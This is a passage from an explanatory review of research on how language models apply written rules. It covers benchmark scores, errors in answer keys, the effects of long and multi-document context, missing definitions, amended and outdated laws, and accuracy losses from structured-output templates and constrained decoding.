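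That is plausible, but the paper's past corrections are a reason for some caution. An earlier version reported that GPT-5.3 scored 27% on a set of insurance cases. The true figure was 64%; the test software had cut off some of the model's responses and counted them as errors. The researchers also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4 when they couldn't reproduce it. A change in a model's score can come from the model, its default settings or the test itself.

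The strongest models still made occasional mistakes on harder cases. The researchers wrote 20 new insurance cases with more interacting clauses, and three of the four model configurations they tried wrongly approved the same claim, which was for damage done while reaching a defective part. An earlier clause had already excluded the claim, so the models should not have reached the later clause that restores cover for such damage on projects worth at least £100 million. The project was worth £200 million, so it met that threshold.

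GPT-5.4 solved that case when the researchers set its reasoning effort to "low", but failed at the default setting, where it answered without extended reasoning. This suggests that some failures happen because the model answers before working through the rule. It is only one case, though, and the agents in RuleTrek often failed despite having up to 200 steps.

#### How the rule engine compares

In the rule engine, by contrast, a language model translates the law into formal logic, and ordinary software then evaluates the resulting formula, which is much like the one for the three pilots above. The software can't skip an exception in the formula or apply one in reverse.

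The engine got all 225 cases in the main benchmark right, but that is weak evidence of how well it would handle a new law. Simpson and colleagues gave it a correct set of formal rules and graded it against those same rules. They acknowledge that if the formal version of a law is wrong, the engine will apply the law wrongly every time.

A fairer comparison uses 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tests. The engine, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract the facts from each case, got 94.8% right. Working alone, Claude Opus 4.7 got 92.6% and Sonnet 4.6 got 91.8%. GPT-5.4 got only 63%, but the researchers attribute most of that gap to the format of the prompt. The engine's advantage over the two Claude models is statistically significant but small overall. It was larger on some tasks that combine several conditions, such as one about loan agreements, where the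 engine got 27 of 27 right and Sonnet 4.6 got 16, though Opus 4.7 got 26.

### When the rules are new to the model

A model may also misapply a rule because it learned a different one in training. Most of the insurance, tax and immigration rules in these tests resemble material that models have seen. CL-bench, a benchmark by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses rules and facts that models are unlikely to know. Experts invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real definitions and documents, and drew on little-known specialist sources.

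The benchmark has 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks, and the documents contain everything the model needs. When Dou and colleagues withheld the documents, the model they tested solved less than 1% of the tasks, so memory alone is rarely enough. With the documents and reasoning switched on, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. GPT-5.1 is older than any of the OpenAI models in RuleTrek, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

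In the researchers' error analysis, a leading cause of failure was that models ignored the documents' contents. Some of the altered material directly contradicts what models learned in training, so a model that relies on its training will apply a real rule that doesn't hold in the case. Models also failed because they handled long documents poorly and didn't follow instructions.

A model could score as low as 23.7% while getting most of each answer right, if an answer must meet every requirement to count as a solution. Each task has an average of 16.6 *rubrics*, which are separate requirements that a good answer should meet, so errors would compound as they do in the travel claim. Assuming independence, a model that met each requirement 92% of the time would meet all of them in about 25% of tasks (0.92^16.6 ≈ 0.25). In practice, the requirements for one answer tend to be met or missed together,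 so the true rate for each requirement could be well below 92%.

Whether such a strict standard is fair depends on the task. An essay that covers 15 of 16 points may still be useful, but getting one of 16 conditions wrong in a payment decision may mean paying the wrong amount.

### Could the answer keys be wrong?

All these results depend on the benchmark's answers being correct. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) checked nine public benchmarks that test how models apply written policies, and found errors in the answers, the grading software and the questions.

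One example comes from RuleArena, a benchmark that includes 300 tax problems. On the tax form, the taxpayer subtracts one line from another and enters zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the official answers did not replace negative results with zero. In one problem it carried forward −$1,090, so the official answer was a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. A model that followed the form correctly got no credit. Fixing this mistake changed 27 of the 300 official answers, or 9%.

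A grading error can distort results much more. The software for one set of 96 tax questions in LegalBench deleted decimal points from the models' answers, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. When Xiao and Cai corrected the software and graded the same answers again, the share it accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. The nine LegalBench tasks that Simpson and colleagues used don't include those questions.

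Errors can also make a model look better than it is. In one simulated office task, an agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether they can afford it. The grading software checks only the cost, so it gives full marks even to a reply that gets whether they can afford it backwards. Another benchmark, DeonticBench, includes a reference program that reaches the right tax exemption by mistakenly counting the taxpayer's father twice and leaving out the taxpayer.

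Xiao and Cai's audit can't show how common such errors are overall, because they chose the benchmarks deliberately and looked closely at selected cases. They also didn't examine RuleTrek, RuleWeaver, CL-bench or the spacecraft cases.

Those benchmarks also have weaknesses. Language models wrote most of the scenarios in RuleTrek and RuleWeaver, although people checked them. In the first review of RuleTrek, 56 of the 240 cases failed at least one check, and the researchers revised cases until all passed. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that a non-lawyer wrote the expected answers to their insurance cases and that no insurance professional has confirmed them.

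Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain most of the failures. If 9% of the official answers in RuleTrek were wrong, as in the RuleArena tax problems, correcting them could add at most 9 points to GPT-6.1-Sol's score, leaving it about 30 points short of perfect even with the rules supplied. A serious fault in the grading software could have a larger effect, but it would have to leave the tax cases unaffected, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 92.3 on them with the rules supplied.

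A reader can check some of the clearest failures by hand, without an answer key. In the examples of the unpaid fees rule, the one-time protective spell and the 59-year-old pilot, the answer follows directly from the text.

The PostgreSQL scores in RuleTrek are harder to interpret. No model scored above 32, even with the rules supplied. The cases may simply be difficult, since they involve the most rules and the longest chains of dependencies. But a faulty answer key or an overly strict grader would also produce uniformly low scores. An independent audit of those 30 cases would help identify the cause.

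## Does combining several documents add a difficulty of its own?

Combining several documents probably does add a difficulty of its own, but the number of documents seems to matter less than how they affect one another. Adding documents to a prompt usually also makes the text longer and the answer take more steps, and one document may amend another, define its terms, refer to it or contradict it. A model that does worse with four documents than with one could be failing because of any of these changes or because of the number of documents itself, so researchers have to vary these factors one at a time.

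| What changes | In the travel claim | How to test it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | Four documents to read instead of one | Add irrelevant text to the same problem |
| Number of documents | Four | Divide the same amount of text among more documents |
| Inference steps | About six | Ask questions that take more steps about the same text |
| Relations between documents | B amends A, and C decides whether B's exception applies | Keep the text the same and change which document governs |

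### Longer text

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues tested whether models do worse on long inputs even when they can find everything they need. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant essays between the two. The problems included adding three numbers from a list of 50, school maths and multiple-choice questions.

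In a separate run, the researchers asked the models to recite each problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In one prompt, the model is given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and has to find x3. It answers 146 when there are no spaces. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it repeats all three facts correctly but then answers that x3 can't be worked out because x2 is unknown.

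They then *masked* the filler, preventing the model from using those tokens at all. At 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy on the sums still fell from 97% to 47%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 66% to 32%. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the evidence and the question. Distance isn't the whole explanation, though, because accuracy also fell, by up to 20%, when the researchers put the blank spaces first and kept the evidence right next to the question.

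Larger models did much better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o still got every sum right, and its accuracy on school maths fell from 87.8% to 80.8%. Gemini 2.0's accuracy on the maths rose. The Claude results are hard to use because the published table gives identical figures for two different tasks.

To remedy this, Du and colleagues have the model copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contains only that evidence and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. On RULER, a standard test of long inputs, it raised GPT-4o's scores by up to 4 points. The method depends on the model copying the right passages. If it left out the amendment in the travel claim, it could not find the right limit in the second prompt.

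Newer models also do worse when a prompt contains irrelevant text. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level maths problems. Each problem appeared alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare, or together with a second, unrelated problem.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | After Shakespeare | With a second problem | Change in reasoning length after Shakespeare |
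|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 62.4% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 52.8% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 67.0% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 65.0% | −21% |

Adding Shakespeare text lowered the models' scores by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, while adding a second problem lowered them by about 10 to 20. In their text, Rodionov and colleagues report drops of 9 to 15%, which match the results for the second problem rather than for Shakespeare.

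Gemini 3 Flash had the largest cut in reasoning, 74%, on science questions in a chat that already contained another problem, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. On the same questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell by about 21 points when they followed text by Shakespeare. Among 30 of the maths problems examined more closely, most of the fall in accuracy was on the medium and hard ones.

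Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the model's first candidate answer, when it might have checked its work. To test whether the irrelevant text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no irrelevant text in the prompt, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. With the irrelevant text, it also wrote words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often.

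Irrelevant text also made Qwen3-32B more confident in the same traces. It gave its highest confidence rating to 62% of them when the prompt contained only the problem, and to 90% when the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. A template with a "confidence" field could therefore show "high" more often just because the prompt was longer.

Another experiment suggests that less checking is only part of the reason models make more mistakes. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, to keep reasoning at length despite irrelevant text. After 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, its reasoning traces were only 9% shorter than normal, compared with 40% before the training. Its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 89.8%, about as much as before the training. The model may have learned to write more checks without making them more effective.

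Results on real documents are similar, though less controlled. On *CL-bench*, the test of unfamiliar rules by Dou and colleagues, every model did worse as the documents got longer, at every level of reasoning effort. Extra effort made little difference below 4,000 tokens and helped more models on longer material. Longer sets of documents may also contain harder rules, so length may not explain all of the decline.

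### More documents in the same amount of text

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, varied the number of documents while keeping the total length fixed. In one of their examples, a model has to give the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics. It has to learn from one document that St. Louis hosted the games, from another that St. Louis is in Missouri, and from a third that Missouri's summer average is 75°F.

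The experiment had four steps:

1. Start with a question and 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, of which two to four contain the information needed and the rest are on related topics.
2. Remove some of the unneeded paragraphs, leaving 15, then 10, then 8, and finally only the two to four that matter.
3. After each removal, lengthen the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from their own Wikipedia pages until the total length is the same as before.
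4. Keep the needed information in roughly the same place, and score each answer by how many words it shares with the correct one.

Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 generally scored 5 to 10% higher with fewer documents, although the effect was weaker in their smaller versions. If only length mattered, their scores would have stayed the same. Qwen2 scored about the same with fewer documents. The models scored close to zero without any documents, so they weren't answering from memory.

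In a further test, Levy and colleagues used randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraphs as the unneeded documents, and the larger models did better as the number of documents rose. This makes it doubtful that the number of documents was the cause. Extra documents seem to do harm when they resemble the ones that matter. This also suggests a weakness in the main experiment, because step 3 replaces paragraphs about similar subjects with more text about the same subject, which may be easier to ignore.

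All of these models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at a fixed length on newer ones. The experiment also didn't vary the order of the documents or the wording of the prompt.

An earlier benchmark, *SEAM* (Lior, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), also suggests that length isn't the only problem. It tested seven open models on summarizing, answering questions and matching references to the same person, event or concept across documents, and found no correlation between input length and model success. The inputs were short by current standards, averaging about 700 to 8,200 tokens depending on the dataset, so longer ones might have shown an effect.

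Lior and colleagues argue that collections of documents are hard because the documents repeat and contradict one another, have no natural order, and often don't explain how they relate. A company's policies are such a collection if an amendment doesn't name the clause it replaces.

### More steps in the same text

Problems that take more steps usually have more text, so the effects of steps and length are hard to separate. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) separates them using small logic programs. Each program contains facts and if-then rules, and the model has to decide whether a given statement follows from them. The *depth* of a problem is the length of the longest chain of rules needed to prove the statement. Half of the statements are provable, so guessing would score 50%.

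In the main test, all eight models did well on shallow problems, but most scored close to chance beyond depth 10. The best, GPT-5.5, fell to 67% at depth 20. The programs also grew from about 130 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22, so the drop could be due to depth, length, or both.

The researchers therefore wrote 50 programs of similar length and asked questions of different depths about each one. They tested four open models on these questions: DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three versions of Qwen. The table compares the models' average accuracy on these programs with their accuracy in the main test.

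| Depth | Main test: median length | Main test: accuracy | Shared programs: accuracy (about 2,600 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 tokens | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 tokens | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 tokens | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 tokens | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 tokens | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 tokens | 69.8% | 68.3% |

With length fixed, accuracy fell by 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10 (last column). At depth 0, where the model only has to look up a fact, about 2,500 extra tokens lowered accuracy by almost 14 points (first row). In a statistical model, both effects were significant and similar in size (coefficients of −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth).

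The extra text here consists of other rules and facts in the same notation, whereas in Du and colleagues' tests it was blank. The length effect here therefore probably includes the difficulty of picking out the right rules and facts. Some failures may not be reasoning errors, because the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of space before giving an answer in the main test, even at depth 10.

When the strongest models failed on the deepest problems, they usually labeled a provable statement unprovable, often because they wrongly treated a fact as missing. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro labeled 97 of 100 provable statements unprovable.

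Even the correct answers often had bad reasons. GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 statements unprovable at that depth, but its reasoning summaries identified the fact that was actually missing in only 34 cases. In another 21, they named provable facts as missing. GPT-5.5 classified the summaries itself, and the researchers checked a tenth of the problems by hand. A template filled in this way would contain the right decision but explain it incorrectly.

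Megagon Labs' *Beyond the Single Document*, a summary of three of the research group's papers from 2025, describes HoloBench, a test in which models filter, compare and combine facts scattered through a long text. The models' scores depended more on the amount of relevant information in the text than on the text's length. This fits the idea that combining facts is hard in itself, although the models are older than those in the logic test.

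### When another document defines the term

Contracts often define a word in one place and use it in another. In one distribution agreement, "Trademarks" means only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. A model given only that clause is likely to conclude wrongly that the distributor must report use of a similar name that isn't on the list.

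In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested this kind of error by asking questions with and without the relevant definition. On questions about an invented vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 69.9% right without the definitions and 96.6% with them. When the model wrote its own explanation of each term instead, it got only 70.8% right.

Without definitions, GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of questions wrong when a common word had a special meaning, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for common words used normally. This may be because it is easier to notice that a definition is missing when the word is unfamiliar.

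The newest GPT models had little difficulty using a definition they were given. On a separate set of short questions that stated a new meaning for a word, GPT-6-astra followed it 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, compared with 63.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For the GPT models, then, the larger risk is that the definition is missing from the text they are given. Many systems search a collection and show the model only a few passages, and in Wu and Xiao's experiments with contracts, only 29 to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages included the relevant definition.

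Supplying the definition fixed only about half of the errors on real contracts. Some of the remaining errors may come from the answer key, which a model wrote. When two other models checked samples of 20 questions, both agreed with the key on 18 of the invented-vocabulary questions but on only 13 of the contract questions.

### A cross-reference that leads nowhere

A model can also identify a reference to another clause but fail to use what that clause contains. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) had models translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into formal if-then rules. One clause allows a company to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with clause 8.2.1(c), (d) or (e).

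The models correctly created a condition for compliance with clause 8.2.1(c). But they never used that condition when they translated the clauses it referred to, so nothing in the finished rules could make it true, and software working from them could never close a complaint on that ground. In the travel claim, this would be like writing "unless the hotel is on the conference list" and never checking the list.

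Giving the models all the clauses in one prompt didn't solve the problem, so missing text alone doesn't explain the missing connection. The single prompt also had mixed effects on the translations overall. Out of 52 expert-written rules, GPT-4o matched 32 when it worked clause by clause and 29 when it was given all the clauses together. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 31 to 23, but o4-mini rose from 30 to 36.

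The models also gave the same idea different names in different clauses, such as "resolve in 15 days" and "resolved by 15 days", which prevents software from linking the rules. Human coders have trouble with this too. In an earlier experiment that Horner and colleagues describe, experienced coders working independently chose exactly the same terms at most 10% of the time.

This evidence comes from 22 short excerpts and doesn't give a failure rate. Translating a clause into logic is also a different task from deciding a case, so a model that leaves a reference unconnected in a formal rule might still follow that reference when answering a question.

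### Amended and outdated documents

The travel claim depends on an amendment, and models also have trouble applying amendments. Prior and colleagues (2025) had models apply amendment instructions to statutes and write out the resulting text. According to *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), the models' text matched the correct version exactly for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. Errors that build up from one amendment to the next could explain the drop. Exact matching is a strict standard, however, since one misplaced comma would make the text count as wrong.

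A model may reproduce a law it memorized in training instead of the amended text in the prompt. *BLT* (2023) found that Claude-2.1 did this in only 17 of 1,000 tests.

An older law may still govern older events, so always choosing the newest text doesn't work. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) counts it as an error to apply the contract provisions of China's Civil Code to a case that the earlier Contract Law governs. A single case may also need both old and new text. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) includes questions on German law in which at least one provision applies in an earlier version while others may apply in their current form.

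Using the wrong version can damage the reasoning more than the final answer. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test based on Thai court cases, gave 13 models the relevant sections of law in either their current version or the version that applied to the case. For sections that had since changed, the models agreed with the court 57.6% of the time with the current version and 59.2% with the applicable one. For repealed sections, the figures were 53.9% and 58.4%.

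Those differences are small, but on repealed sections, the average reasoning score among answers that agreed with the court was about a fifth lower with the current text. On amended sections, the models cited the right section numbers with either version. Checking only the decision and the citation would therefore miss much of the loss in quality.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) examines what happens when a model that already gives the current answer receives an outdated document. Its 317 questions concern advice or rules that have changed in medicine, law, software and platform policy. GPT-5.5 stopped giving its correct answer on 74 of 83 medical questions after receiving one outdated document.

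That figure is hard to interpret because people often give a model a document so that it will follow the document. Llama switched to a wrong answer 30% of the time and Qwen 37% when they weren't told to trust the document. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when they were explicitly told to follow it.

In another experiment, closer to the travel claim, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same document under two dates, one from when its advice still applied and one from after something else had replaced it. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers.

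When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less. For the travel policy, this suggests marking the $200 limit in document A as ending on 1 March, instead of relying on the model to infer this from document B.

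The experiment doesn't directly test a case like the travel claim, where two documents disagree, because the models had one document and their own knowledge. An explicit end date may work just as well there, but someone would need to test it.

### Invented content in summaries

In most of the errors described so far, the model misuses text that exists. When models summarize several documents, they also add content that none of the documents contain. Megagon Labs reports that up to 75% of the summaries in its tests contained invented content, which tended to appear near the end of the summary. When the documents contained nothing relevant to the requested topic, GPT-4o still wrote a plausible summary nearly half the time.

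The researchers examined more than 700 statements from the multi-document summaries by hand. They found that models overgeneralized, ignored instructions and filled gaps with plausible material. The lab's account gives no comparable rate for single documents, so it can't show how much of the invention was due to having several.

### Is attention to blame?

A common explanation for all these problems is that extra text overwhelms a model or diverts its *attention*, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Horner and colleagues suggest that extra context overwhelmed their models when scores fell slightly, but they didn't test this.

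Distraction can't fully explain the effect of length, because accuracy still fell in Du and colleagues' masking test, where the models couldn't attend to the filler at all. They think a bias in training makes models handle long distances badly. Their results fit that explanation, but they didn't vary the training to test it. Rodionov and colleagues found only brief mentions of the Shakespeare in the traces, where it was dismissed as irrelevant. They measured how the reasoning changed but don't claim to know what causes the change inside the model.

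Ahmed and colleagues measured attention directly, in Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the date of the question, with the document still valid on one date and outdated on the other. Copying the model's internal state at the question's date from one prompt into the other strongly shifted the model's preference between the old and new answers. Copying the state at the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

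Attention produced most of the effect at the point where it first became clear. Some of the same components also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers, so they don't seem to be specific to outdated documents. The researchers used at most 20 cases per model, and in all of them the model already preferred the right answer on both dates. The experiment therefore explains how these models use a date successfully, but not why they often fail to.

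## Does having to fill a template make the reasoning worse?

Having to fill a template can make a model's reasoning worse, but the loss is usually a few percentage points, and some newer models show almost none. Researchers have argued since 2024 about the size and cause of the loss.

The argument began when Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that format restrictions lower accuracy on reasoning tasks. They compared free answers with three ways of getting a format, listed here from the strictest to the loosest:

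- **JSON mode:** the software forces the model to write valid JSON.
- **Format instructions:** the prompt asks for a format, but nothing enforces it.
- **Conversion afterwards:** the model answers in ordinary language, and a second step puts the answer into the format.

For most models, answering freely and then converting the answer to the required format scored almost the same as answering freely. Llama 3 8B scored slightly lower because the conversion sometimes introduced mistakes. Formats also helped on some tasks. On DDXPlus, a test of medical diagnosis, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode, and *Let Me Speak Freely?* suggests that narrowing the possible answers prevented some errors. Applying a rule can involve both reasoning in steps and choosing from a limited set of answers. The travel claim, for example, takes about six steps and ends in a choice between a few decisions.

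Kurt's rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, disputed the evaluations behind the claim. It came from .txt, a company that makes software for structured output and so has a stake in the answer. According to *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a blog post that re-examined both sides, the rebuttal traced most of the loss for Llama 3 8B to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a second model to extract the answers. The post accepts those criticisms but still concludes that structured output can hurt performance. When Geng and colleagues tested constrained decoding on three similar tasks, they used the rebuttal's prompts for two and corrected a bad example that Kurt had pointed out in the prompt for the third.

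### How large is the loss?

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, ran a much larger test. They define the *format tax* as a subtraction:

format tax = accuracy with free-form output − accuracy when a format is required

Lee and colleagues compared how accurately ten models solved problems when they answered freely and when they had to use JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting. If a model solved 70% of problems freely and 64% in JSON, for example, its drop in accuracy would be 6 points. The problems were competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Each template had only two fields, one for the reasoning and then one for the answer. A right answer counted even if the output broke the format, so the drop doesn't include formatting mistakes.

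These are the averages over all three tests, with the models' hidden reasoning switched off:

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change when the prompt asks for a format | Change when software also enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
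| Nemotron3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open models, the first six in the table, did worse on average when they had to follow a format. Lee and colleagues compared 144 combinations of open model, test, format and enforcement with free-form answers. The difference was statistically significant in 76 combinations, and in 72 of those the formatted answers did worse. No format was consistently the worst.

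The three newer closed models did no worse on average when the prompt merely asked for a format. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and includes only inexpensive models from three companies, and Lee and colleagues can't tell what made them robust.

GPT-5.4-nano's −15.9 comes from enforcement in formats other than JSON. On maths in XML, its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. In one output it filled the answer field with "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which is valid XML but doesn't answer the problem. The older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% under the same conditions, so the newer model was worse at this task. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI trained the newer model on JSON and the training didn't carry over to other formats.

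Some of the apparent drop in scores from requiring a format was a scoring error, much as the critics of the 2024 paper had argued. Lee and colleagues first used a program to find and compare the maths answers, and it often failed to recognize right answers inside markup. When they used a model as the judge instead, the average drop on maths shrank from 10.1 points to 6.6.

The loss also appeared in writing tasks, which have no single right answer. Asking for LaTeX lowered the quality scores of five models by about 5 to 16 points out of 100. A judge that saw the text without the markup gave much the same scores, so the writing itself was worse.

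### Is the request or the enforcement to blame?

A template can make the reasoning worse in two ways. Asking for a format in the prompt may change how the model writes, and constrained decoding then blocks some of the tokens it would have chosen. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by giving the open models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding.

The comparison covered 72 combinations of model, test and format, and 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of those, the effect appeared when the prompt merely asked for the format, and the other three showed it only when the format was enforced. On average, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points and enforcing it lowered them by 1.6.

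Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Assuming valid and invalid outputs were equally accurate, the share of outputs that were well-formed but wrong rose from about 24% to about 41%. In Li's restaurant test, enforcement also changed the share of fully correct records by less than two percentage points for the two largest models.

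Enforcement doesn't always have such a small effect. In Lee and colleagues' figures for maths in JSON, averaged across the six open models, requesting the format lowered scores by 6.6 points, while requesting and enforcing it lowered them by 11.0. Enforcement therefore accounted for about 40% of the loss.

One explanation for why a request for two labelled fields makes a model worse at maths is that the model writes less. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than the free-form answers to the same question. Right answers turned wrong most often, over 40% of the time, where the format had shortened or lengthened the output most. Some of those answers would have changed on a second attempt even without the format, because the models chose their words partly at random. The pattern fits the idea that templates lead models to write out less of their working, but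 it is only a correlation.

### Can enforcement turn a right answer into a wrong one?

Constrained decoding changes the probability of each token by a simple formula:

P_C(t) = P(t) × v(t) ÷ Z

P(t) is the model's own probability for token t given the text so far, v(t) is 1 if t is valid and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total probability of the valid tokens.

The odds between valid choices stay the same at a single token, as in the earlier example of the nightly limit, but over several tokens they can change a great deal. Suppose that the decision field in the travel claim accepts only "Approve in full" and "Reduce to limit". The model has worked out that the lower limit applies, but it usually words the decision differently. The numbers are invented:

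| What the model would write | Right decision? | Valid entry? | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve at the lower limit | Yes | No | 54% | 0% |
| Reduce to limit | Yes | Yes | 40% | 40% |
| Approve in full | **No** | Yes | 6% | **60%** |

The model starts with "Approve" 60% of the time, and the software allows this because a valid entry starts with that word. The next word would usually be "at", but the software blocks it. The only valid ending left is "in full", so the model approves the full payment when it would usually have reduced it. Discarding invalid outputs and trying again would have produced the wrong decision only 13% of the time (6 out of 46). Some decoding methods aim for that result, but they can't remove the part of the harm to reasoning that comes from asking for the template.

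Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, a study from October 2026, offer a proof that seems to rule this problem out. They keep the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning the same, and assume that the right answer is valid under the constraint. For an answer of T tokens, the formula then gives:

P_C(right answer) = P(right answer) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

No Z can be greater than 1, so the probability of the right answer can only rise or stay the same. In the travel example, "Reduce to limit" stays at 40%. The wrong entry rises from 6% to 60% because its second Z is only 0.1.

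The proof holds because Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as right only if it is also in the required format. "Approve at the lower limit" fails that standard, so accuracy is 40% both before and after enforcement. Lee and colleagues count right answers in any format, so by their measure accuracy would fall from 94% to 40%. A business whose software rejects invalid entries has reason to prefer the stricter count. But although accuracy by that count stays at 40%, enforcement turns the 54% of outputs that used to stop the program into wrong decisions that it accepts.

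The proof also assumes the reasoning is fixed. Nguyen and colleagues say the effect could be positive or negative when the constraint covers the reasoning too, as it does when the model has to reason inside a JSON field.

In experiments with open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding whenever the prompt and expected format were the same. Much of the gain came from making outputs readable. Constrained decoding raised Gemma 2-9B's accuracy on school maths from 0% to 86.7%, but only 0.2% of the model's unconstrained outputs had been readable. On another task, joining the last letters of four names, Qwen3-8B already followed the format, and constrained decoding did not change its accuracy of 75.6%.

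Rules that excluded impossible answers helped more, by up to 17.4 points. In one case the model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y, then wrote "aaday". A rule requiring exactly four letters, which every right answer has, changed this to "aady". A rule like this can't correct the travel claim, because $480 and $570 are both possible payments.

Nguyen and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues on the main point, which is that most of the loss comes from the prompt and the format it asks for. The gap remained in many cases even when software enforced the format on both sides of the comparison:

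| Model | School maths: working inside JSON | School maths: working first, then JSON | Last letters: working inside JSON | Last letters: working first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.8% | 77.8% | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 43.8% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% | 75.8% | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 91.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 93.9% | 88.9% | 92.8% |

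The gap is largest for some of the older and smaller models and only a few points for the newer ones. On a harder version with eight names, SmolLM3-3B produced readable JSON 99.8% of the time but got no answers right.

One of their side experiments resembles the invented travel example. They asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the software blocked those words and allowed only alternatives such as "Good" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. Nguyen and colleagues see this as promising for filtering out banned words, because most correct answers stayed correct. The drop also shows that enforcing a schema can reduce accuracy when it doesn't permit the entries the prompt asks for.

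### Small models under a hard schema

The clearest increase in well-formed wrong answers comes from models small enough to run on a phone. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three such models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on short puzzles and compared asking for JSON with enforcing it. The enforced schema had room only for an answer.

| | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
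| Valid outputs | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answers, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
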